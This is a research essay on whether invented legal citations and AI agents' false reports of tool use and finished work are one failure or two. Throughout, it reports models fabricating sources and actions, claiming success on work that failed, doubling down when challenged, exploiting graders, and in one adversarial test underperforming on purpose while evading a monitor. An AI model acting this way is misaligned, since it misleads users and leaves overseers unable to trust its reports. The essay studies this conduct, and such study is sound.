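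He also trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to choose between a holding and "none", one on the correct answers and the other on probabilities from the decision model Jev. The copy trained on Jev's probabilities was more cautious. When no holding was correct, it wrongly chose one in 31.2% of items, compared with 38.1% for the other copy. But when there was a correct holding, it chose "none" in 24.6% of items, compared with 7.2%. Across all items, the two copies made wrong citations at nearly the same rate, about 19% and 20%. By Demir's formula, the cautious copy would be preferable only if a wrong citation were more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary review.

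### Which remedies work on both failures

| Remedy | Invented citations | False reports of tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and signed promises | Possibly, through the person who files | No |
| Search tools | Yes, strongly | No, and every search is another call to misreport |
| Registry checks and receipts | No | Yes, for calls that do not exist or never ran |
| Comparing the text with a record | Yes, where the database is complete | Yes, where the trace shows the problem |
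| Instructions not to invent | Little | Some, when the tool reports an error |
| Rewards for admitting ignorance or failure | Yes | Yes |

Search is the clearest example of a remedy for fabricated citations that does not carry over to fabricated tool actions. It supplies the knowledge a model lacks when it invents a citation, but an agent that misreports its own work already has a record of what it did. Search tools can also create new opportunities for false reports, as when GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and presented the result as a search.

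Checking against a record works for both fabricated citations and fabricated tool actions, but a missing record is stronger evidence of fabrication for tool actions. The harness logs every call, so if the trace contains no test run, the agent did not run the tests. A case missing from CourtListener may still be real, which is why citation checkers raise so many false alarms. Both checks are less reliable when the record exists but the model has misdescribed it, because the checker then has to read an opinion or judge whether a table is complete, which a simple lookup can't do.

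Instructions reduced fabricated tool results somewhat, but they transfer poorly to legal arguments. Demir cites a study in which most models wrote legal arguments that had no factual basis, despite being told to stop in that case.

Rewarding admissions should in principle reduce both failures, because a model that invents a case and an agent that falsely claims to have run a test both avoid admitting something. But there is little evidence that training on one carries over to the other. Three months after reporting large reductions in false tool reports for GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which invented case citations more often than the best GPT-4o release in the test by Liu and colleagues. The comparison is loose because OpenAI described training on impossible tasks only for its reasoning model, and the free version of ChatGPT did not necessarily use a reasoning model.

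## Is this one kind of failure or two?

Training a model to admit that it cannot finish a task might also make it less likely to invent a court case, but only if the two failures have something in common. They are clearly one kind of failure if the same cause produces both. Researchers can rarely observe a cause directly, but they can check whether the model had the same kind of information available each time it went wrong, whether the same remedies work on both failures, and whether models that fabricate citations more often also fabricate tool actions more often.

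The same false statement can have different causes, so its wording cannot settle whether there is one kind of failure or two. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and complete a familiar pattern. It may have mixed evidence but go along with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or the false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call the statement behavioral deception when it is a side effect of training, and strategic deception when the model selects it to advance an objective.

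### Applying the four tests

Invented cases and false tool reports have at least one plausible cause in common, grading that scores a convincing invention above an honest admission. The experiment on snapshots of o3 showed that training can tie a model's honesty about its work to what it has learned about its grader, but nobody has run a matching experiment on citations. Other causes apply to only one of the failures. The rarity of a fact in the training text explains a wrong page number but not a false report that an agent ran a test. A harness that skips a requested tool call cannot explain the invented cases in *Mata*, where there was no tool to call.

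Judged by what information was available to the model, these seem to be two kinds of failure. An agent's context usually contains the trace of its tool calls, while nothing in ChatGPT's context listed the decisions that courts had made. But a model also stores information in its weights, and in *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) show that even ordinary factual errors differ in whether the model had the answer. They put short trivia questions to three small open models. If a model consistently failed a direct question, they counted it as lacking the answer. If it consistently succeeded, they asked again in other settings that tended to draw out errors, so any error came from a model that had just shown it could answer.

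To check this sorting, they used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. Steering should help only if the model already has the answer. It reduced errors by as much as 22% where the model had the answer and by less than 8% where it did not. Most errors remained in both groups, and a trivia answer is much simpler than a legal holding. Still, an invented case could belong to either group. Sometimes no decision supports the user's argument, and sometimes the model has a suitable real case in its weights but invents one anyway.

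The remedies also suggest two kinds of failure. Search helps only with invented cases, and nobody has shown that rewarding a model for honest admissions in one setting reduces fabrication in the other.

The hardest test to apply is whether the two failure rates move together, because few researchers measure both failures in the same models. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that 42% tested claims about the outside world, and far fewer fell into the categories that cover citations and claims about a model's own capabilities. OpenAI's releases allow a rough comparison between each new model and its predecessor.

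| New model | Measure of invented facts | Change | Measure of false reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Wrong answers to short factual questions | Down 13% | Deceptive answers when the browsing tool was broken | Down 82% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Errors in long factual answers | Down over 80% | Same as above | Down 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Guesses on questions it failed to answer correctly | Down 45% | Misleading statements about its coding work | Down about 75% |

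All of these rates fell, but whether they fell by similar amounts depends on the benchmark. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on prompts asking for biographies and other long answers, about the same improvement as with broken tools. It barely improved on short questions about obscure facts, possibly because a model can leave a doubtful detail out of a biography but must either answer a short question or abstain.

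Rates that fall together are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism when the developer worked on both problems for the same release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. A better test would be to target only one failure and then measure both.

### Who counts one kind, and who counts two

Lin and colleagues make the broadest case for one kind of failure in their survey of hallucination in agents. They count errors at any stage of an agent's work as hallucinations, so a false report of completed work would be an execution hallucination. On this view, an agent that falsely claims to have run a test and a chatbot that invents a case have made the same sort of error, but the agent's errors can cause harm in more ways because it can do more than write text.

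This definition's breadth is also a weakness, because it covers an agent that misunderstands the user's goal or carries out steps in the wrong order, and neither error involves a false report. Lin and colleagues also describe an older division of hallucinations in plain text into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. An invented case is a factuality error, while a false account of the trace is closer to a faithfulness error because the contrary evidence was in the model's input. Researchers who use one word for both failures have therefore often divided it into types.

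Reports from o3 users give more concrete support to the case for one kind of failure. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collected many of them soon after the model's release. When one user was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another user asked about his chances as an alternate for a Fulbright grant. o3 told him that about a third of alternates are promoted, and when he asked for sources, it cited sources including private chats and in-person question sessions.

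The Fulbright answer is hard to place in either class. o3 fabricated a citation to a private chat, but it could only have had that source by taking part in a conversation, so it also fabricated an experience. These examples are users' own posts, and people tend to share the most absurd answers, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that one model can invent both sources and actions in the same answer to support a claim that the user has questioned.

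Both failures also tend to continue under questioning. ChatGPT told Schwartz that his cases were on Westlaw, and o3 blamed a closed Python session. Simhi and colleagues cite earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model that has given one wrong answer makes further false claims to explain it. Because snowballing can follow any early error, the shared pattern shows how models maintain a fabrication when challenged, but not that the fabrications began in the same way.

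OpenAI treats the two as separate. Its GPT-5 system card covers hallucination and deception in different sections. OpenAI measures hallucination by having a grading model with web access check the factual claims in an answer, and tests for deception by examining the model's reasoning and actions. Smyth and colleagues make a similar distinction between hallucination and overclaiming.

The strongest argument for this division is that some chains of thought contain the truth. One pseudonymous user in Mowshowitz's collection reported that o3's visible reasoning on a hard puzzle included a plan to fabricate an answer to satisfy him. When a model writes that it has no answer and then gives one anyway, the cause is not a lack of knowledge.

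But that argument divides fabrications by whether the model knew it was inventing them, not by whether they were citations or tool actions. o1-preview's recipe links were citations, and its chain of thought included a plan to make them up. OpenAI found those links while monitoring for deception. Under OpenAI's definition, then, a fabricated citation can be deception, and a false tool report can be hard to classify if the model writes no chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that models without readable reasoning may have similar problems, which are much harder to study.

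Shi and colleagues take a position between these two. They place fabricated citations and overclaimed access to tools in the same column of their classification, because both assert something false instead of leaving out a truth or framing one misleadingly. The two go in different rows because the first misrepresents where information came from and the second misrepresents what the model can do. A false report that the tests passed has no obvious row, because it is both a claim about the world, like a wrong date, and part of the agent's account of how it reached its result.

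They also set a high bar for calling a falsehood strategic. The model must pursue an objective, represent misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and select the output for that reason. On the available evidence, the recipe links don't meet this standard. o1-preview planned to write plausible addresses, but the published account shows no reasoning about what the user would believe. The late o3 snapshot came closer when its reasoning described its own promise to a supervisor as deception. Most invented cases and most false reports of tool use come with no such evidence, so by this standard both would belong at the behavioral end.

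### Indifference to truth

A third group of writers thinks that asking what a model knew or intended is the wrong way to sort its falsehoods. They start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who choose their words to make an impression and do not care whether what they say is true.

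Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit". According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the three distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. The soft version avoids the question of whether a program can intend anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends the point to any process that is rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter".

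If that is right, an invented case and an invented test run are one kind of failure. In both, training shaped the model to write text that satisfies a reader, and the truth had too little influence on what it wrote.

Liang and colleagues turned this into an experiment. They built shopping assistants on small Llama models and gave each assistant a table of product features that the customer could not see. The customer wanted one feature, and the researchers varied whether the table marked it as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest of three products. They then compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

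| Entry in the assistant's table | Assistant claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An unknown feature roughly resembles a request for a case the model does not know, and a feature marked absent resembles a trace that contradicts the agent's report. The same training greatly increased false claims in both situations, which is the most direct evidence that one cause can produce both. Liang and colleagues conclude that the effect was larger when the truth was unknown, but the relative increase was larger for absent features, where false claims rose nearly sixfold, compared with roughly fourfold for unknown ones.

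The comparison is limited because the models are small and a cheerful claim about a phone's features is much less specific than a volume and page number. The assistant could also see that the entry was unknown, whereas a model that has never encountered a case gets no such signal. This part of the experiment is therefore closer to a tool call that returns an empty result.

Liang and colleagues also measured indifference itself. They asked each model multiple-choice questions to find the probability p that it gave to a statement being true, and recorded whether the model asserted the statement when it talked to the customer (y = 1) or denied it (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

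BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

μ₁ is the average p for statements the model asserted, and μ₀ is the average for those it denied. σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements the model asserted. r is the correlation between the model's internal rating of whether a statement is true and whether it asserts or denies the statement.

Suppose an agent finishes five of its ten jobs. When asked privately, it gives a probability of 0.9 to having finished each of those five and 0.1 to having finished each of the others. The table shows the index for three reporting habits.

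| Reporting habit | Claims success on finished jobs | Claims success on unfinished jobs | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly always claims success | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always reports the opposite | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −1 | 0 |

The agent that reports the opposite of the truth scores as low as the accurate one, because its claims depend completely on the truth. The agent that nearly always claims success scores high, and it is the one that resembles the agents in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews. Its private estimates are good but have little effect on its reports, so a model can be indifferent to the truth in this sense even when it has the truth available.

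After the training, the index rose by about 0.29 on average. The models' private estimates changed much less than their claims, so the models had not become confused about the products.

Liang and colleagues' index, however, separates bullshit from honest mistakes, in which a model asserts something false that it rates as probably true. Some invented or misattributed cases may be honest mistakes. When GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding in Demir's test, its stated confidence averaged 0.91. If stated confidence is a fair substitute for p, those wrong picks followed from the model's estimates.

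In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) objects to the broader charge made by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. He argues that their case has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and that the word does harm in education, where it works against emerging ways of reducing the risks of AI. He finds the earlier published replies incomplete, but accepts that better-aimed criticism of the technology is possible.

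If a model is indifferent to truth simply because it has no attitudes, the label "indifferent to truth" applies to every sentence it produces, including the true ones. The label would also apply equally to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so it cannot explain why one invented five times as many citations as the other.

Liang and colleagues avoid this problem because their index comes in degrees. Another solution is to ask whether anything in the whole system checks a factual answer before the user sees it, instead of asking about the model's attitudes. By that standard, a chatbot writing a brief from memory would be bullshitting unless it looked up every citation and removed those that failed the check. An agent's summary would meet the standard only if something had compared it with the trace.

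### Six examples

For any fabrication, we can ask whether the model had access, in its context or its weights, to information that would have exposed it, and whether the model showed, for example in its chain of thought, that it had taken that information into account.

| Example | Was the truth available? | Did the model show that it knew? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case, as in *Mata* | Probably not | No |
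| A misquotation of a contract the user pasted into the chat | Yes, in the context | No |
| A claimed code run with no code tool, as with o3's laptop | Yes, in the context | Unknown, since outsiders could not read o3's chain of thought |
| A bank balance filled in after a tool error | The balance was not, but the failure was | Usually not |
| An account of reasoning that the software had deleted | No | No |
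| A false assurance that it skipped no steps, as with o3-mini | Yes, in the same response | Yes |

The invented case and the account of deleted reasoning are the same kind of failure, although one concerns the law and the other the model's own conduct. In both, the model had no record to consult, and the honest reply was to say so. The misquoted contract and the claimed code run are another kind, because the context already contained the evidence against each. Sorting these examples into citations and tool actions would split both pairs.

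The tool error can fall into either group, depending on what the tool returns. If the tool returns a plain error message, the context shows that no balance arrived, and a model that reports one contradicts that context. If the tool returns half the rows of a table without indicating that the rest are missing, the model is in nearly the same position as one that has never encountered a particular legal case. Kaynar and colleagues' honesty instruction helped mainly when the tool returned a plain error message.

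When a chatbot has run no search, its context shows this, so it could always state that it has not looked the case up. The citation may still be correct, because models recall many real cases correctly from their weights, but a claim to have made a tool call is false if the call is missing. This is the best reason to distinguish statements about the model's own actions from statements about the world, even if false statements of both kinds come from the same habit of guessing.

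The column on whether the model showed that it knew is a less reliable basis for classes. It counts GPT-5.6 Sol as knowing that it had not verified an equation only because OpenAI's monitor judged that it knew. In OpenAI's tests with broken tools, the model's chain of thought could contain an honest plan while its final answer was misleading, although *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report from Transformer, describes the model as "sometimes lying".

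This evidence is weaker for later models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitor noticing. Those tests were adversarial, and OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. But if a failure counts as a separate kind only when the model's written reasoning shows it knew its report was false, that kind would shrink as models wrote less down, even if users received just as many false reports. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

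Whether the truth was available to the model is easier to establish, since anyone with the context can look for it there, and methods like Simhi and colleagues' can estimate what the weights hold. Sorting failures by whether the truth was available puts some fabricated citations and some fabricated tool actions in each group. The truth was missing for most invented legal cases and present for most false reports of tool use, so the two look like separate kinds of failure when researchers compare typical examples, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. A developer deciding whether better tools or different training would reduce an agent's false reports would learn more by checking what was in its context than by asking whether it had invented a source or an action.

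## Does the recurrence show that AI systems are hard to align?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what its developers and users intend. An agent that reports a test run it never made is misaligned in that sense, since nobody asked for a false report. It is less clear whether the recurrence of such reports across models shows that alignment is hard in general. There are three main interpretations, which could all be partly true.

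### What each reading predicts

On the engineering reading, fabrication is a defect in an immature technology. Developers trained and scored models in ways that rewarded guessing, and they can change both the training and the scoring. Targeted work should then lower fabrication rates, and developers who do more of it should get better results.

One interpretation of the recurrence is that AI systems are hard to align and fabrication is an early case of a deeper problem. Ryan Greenblatt argues for something close to this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong summarizes the reasoning. When a grader can't tell success from the appearance of success, both earn the same reward, and models end up producing the appearance because it is usually easier. If this is right, fabrication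 should fall where graders can check, persist where they can't, and return in a new form when developers change the training.

One interpretation is that the court cases mostly reflect users' failure to check citations. The number of cases should then depend on how many people draft with AI and what share of them look up the results, so it could rise even as models improved.

### How the predictions have fared

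GPT-5 gave deceptive answers about broken tools and missing images five to ten times less often than o3, after OpenAI trained it on similar tasks. The view that fabrication is a fixable engineering problem predicts this improvement. The view that alignment is hard also predicts it, because a grader can easily check a claim of success on an impossible task.

Three months after GPT-5, GPT-5.1 was passing off calculations as web searches, and false statements about tools then tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported large reductions again with GPT-6 Astra. The problem's quick return in a new form fits the difficulty reading, but OpenAI's repeated reductions fit the engineering reading. Nobody can tell whether each return was smaller than the last, because OpenAI changed its tasks and graders along the way.

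The rise in invented citations after mid-2024 looks more like the result of low priority than of a failed attempt to prevent them. GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as the best GPT-4o release, but these were default models for free users, and there is no sign that OpenAI was working on legal citations in them. Several leading models of late 2026 almost never invented a section of Thai law, even without search.

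The best evidence that the recurrence is an engineering problem is the wide spread between developers on guessing, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the test has an answer key, so it measures behavior that a grader can check, and progress on such behavior would be expected even if AI systems are hard to align.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why effort alone may not explain differences between developers' results. In its analysis, rewarding true answers over false ones does not guarantee truthfulness if the model has come to aim at fluency. Training can settle on truth or on hallucination depending on its starting point or on chance. If real training behaves like this, two developers could work equally hard and get very different results.

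In this recurrence, the best evidence that AI systems are hard to align is that false action reports appeared alongside reasoning training. Transluce found more false claims of tool use in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o, and o3's honesty came to depend on its grader as training went on. The effect isn't inevitable, though, since a later Qwen model with a thinking mode rarely invented tools.

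If the recurrence shows that AI systems are hard to align, then in law, invented cases should fade sooner than misrepresented ones because they are easier to catch. That is roughly what has happened, but ordinary engineering would also remove the easy errors first, so the order doesn't show which explanation is right.

Users with money and staff can be careless too. freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* reports that in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed an urgent brief with more than 40 faulty citations, including nonexistent cases and misquoted authorities. The opposing lawyers caught them. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that users were ignoring the industry's own warnings to check. The growth of Charlotin's list is therefore poor evidence about models. But a careless user can file a case invented by a model only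 if a model has invented one, and carelessness doesn't explain why an agent reports work it did not do.

### The argument over o3

The argument over whether fabrication is evidence about alignment intensified in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, called it the "First model for which I can feel the misalignment" after it drafted an email containing a false claim about something he had done. Mowshowitz, who collected such reports, argued that alignment has to become stronger and more precise as models improve, and that the opposite was happening. He also expected that if developers penalized the false reports they noticed, training would favor the ones they missed.

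He did find it reassuring that o3 misbehaved openly, because it meant that OpenAI was not hiding the problem. METR's evaluators made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to Transformer, they saw OpenAI's detection and disclosure of the model's overt cheating as a good sign that the company could catch something catastrophic. This is less reassuring if models become better at concealment, and GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought already contained fewer warning signs of a false report than GPT-5.5's.

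In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, one commenter doubted that many of o3's claims were lies. The commenter argued that when o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading a document, it could not have fooled anyone and had nothing to gain, since the user would have preferred the true figure of 36 seconds. A person given the same job might have made the claim truthfully. The commenter concluded that o3 was improvising a human character, much as a model does before post-training, and that OpenAI had released it "undercooked". If so, more of the usual post-training would help. Another commenter replied that a model would make exactly this kind of claim if it had learned to exploit other models that graded its work.

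A third predicted that OpenAI and its competitors would hastily patch the behavior within a year. OpenAI patched it in four months, and the calculator trick appeared three months later, so the prediction was right about both the speed and the quality of the patch.

### What researchers and critics argued in 2026

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination as an unintended result of training and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of OpenAI's work on guessing. They tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

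Under right-or-wrong scoring, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would reject it. When each question stated how it would be scored, the remedy did better for every model and every penalty. This supports the engineering reading, because the usual scoring discourages a fix that works.

Without the remedy, however, all four models in the same experiment scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 points, which is worse than if they had never answered, even though the question explained the scoring. At that penalty, a score below zero means they gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones.

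Some researchers think no one will ever fix hallucination completely. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every input. But a model that answers "I don't know" also fails to agree with that standard, so the proof shows that a model can't know everything, not that it has to invent what it doesn't know. OpenAI also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

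In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), Scott Alexander accepts much the same account of guessing but concludes that it is "a story about alignment". He compares the model to a student who would invent a whole essay for a one-in-a-million chance of credit and feel no embarrassment. In his view, the model is good at what its training rewarded, but developers have not managed to make that the same as giving useful advice. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* (Thing of Things) makes the related argument that models can write "I don't know" and often have internal signs of uncertainty, so what is missing is a way to teach them not to make things up.

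One reader of Thing of Things objected that models get very different scores on a hallucination benchmark, so some developers evidently know how to teach restraint. Another blamed the companies for choosing training that rewards confident answers because users like them. On that view, the model is aligned with its maker, which doesn't care much about accuracy.

Greenblatt is more concerned with false reports of work than with invented facts. His evidence comes mainly from running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long periods on difficult tasks. In one case, a script that an agent ran to set up new machines failed with errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. When he asked, the agent turned out to know that the script had failed. He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that the main cause is poor grading of work that is hard to check. He estimates that checklists,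 AI reviewers and other measures solved about 80% of one such problem and 50% of another, but he had to tailor them by hand.

Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that developers will greatly reduce this behavior within a year, and a 45% chance that they will virtually eliminate it. He thinks it very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and no program can check the result. His forecast assumes tasks that are as hard for next year's models as his were for the models he used. Many of the falling rates that developers report need a similar qualification, because developers often rerun tests of fixed difficulty, while Greenblatt sees the most misbehavior near the limit of what a model can do.

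Greenblatt calls the behavior of current models only "some evidence" about how alignment will go. In the LessWrong replies, an AI lab employee wrote that current models do not strategically subvert their training or their overseers, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt's experience with Claude mostly supports the claim about admitting mistakes. Such admissions are also an improvement on o3, which made up more details when Transluce asked about its imaginary Python session.

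Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog divided the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and a random part, and found that the random part increasingly dominates as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. That offers some reassurance, but false reports of work don't fit this pattern well. If they were mostly random, agents would understate what they had done about as often as they overstated it, but Greenblatt almost never sees a model volunteer a doubt about its own work.

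### When persistence counts as evidence

Even writers who expect alignment to fail don't rely on the persistence of fabrication as evidence. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats invented court cases as a sign of both limited ability and misalignment. It notes that a fix would be lucrative and that many people are working on one. This could mean either that they will soon succeed or that the problem is unusually stubborn, and the supplement endorses neither conclusion.

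How much the failure's persistence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was to persist even if it were easy to fix. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much someone should learn from that persistence if they started out thinking "hard to fix" and "easy to fix" were equally likely. The last column is the chance of persistence if the problem is hard, divided by the sum of the chances of persistence if it is hard and if it is easy.

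| Circumstances | Persists if hard to fix | Persists if easy to fix | Probability that it is hard, after it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers spend little on it | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| They work on it, but users prefer confident answers | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| They work on it, and users want honesty | 90% | 20% | 82% |

Neglected problems persist whether or not they are hard to fix, so their persistence is almost no evidence that they are hard. A preference for confident answers can also make a problem persist, because a developer may have a remedy and decide not to use it. Kalai and colleagues write that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, "which impedes adoption". Free chatbots have kept inventing citations in roughly these circumstances.

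Customers pay for agents to do work, so a false report of finished work costs them directly, and OpenAI has trained its models against such reports since at least GPT-5. The increase in false reports between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is therefore stronger evidence than the rise in invented legal cases that alignment is hard, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it spent on the problem. Mowshowitz thinks nearly every developer underinvests in alignment even by commercial standards.

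The evidence that AI systems are hard to align would be stronger if a developer had worked hard to prevent false reports, had customers who wanted honest ones, and had nearly eliminated false reports on work its graders could check, but still found them common on work the graders couldn't check. Neglect would not easily explain that result. If training only on checkable tasks instead made models equally honest about things that are hard to check, such as whether a real case supports a legal argument, that would count just as strongly against the view that alignment is hard, because it would contradict the view's central prediction.

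Some work that is hard to check today could also become checkable. One of the LessWrong replies points out that nobody may be able to judge a strategy memo on the day a model writes it, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed. Developers could train models on those delayed results.
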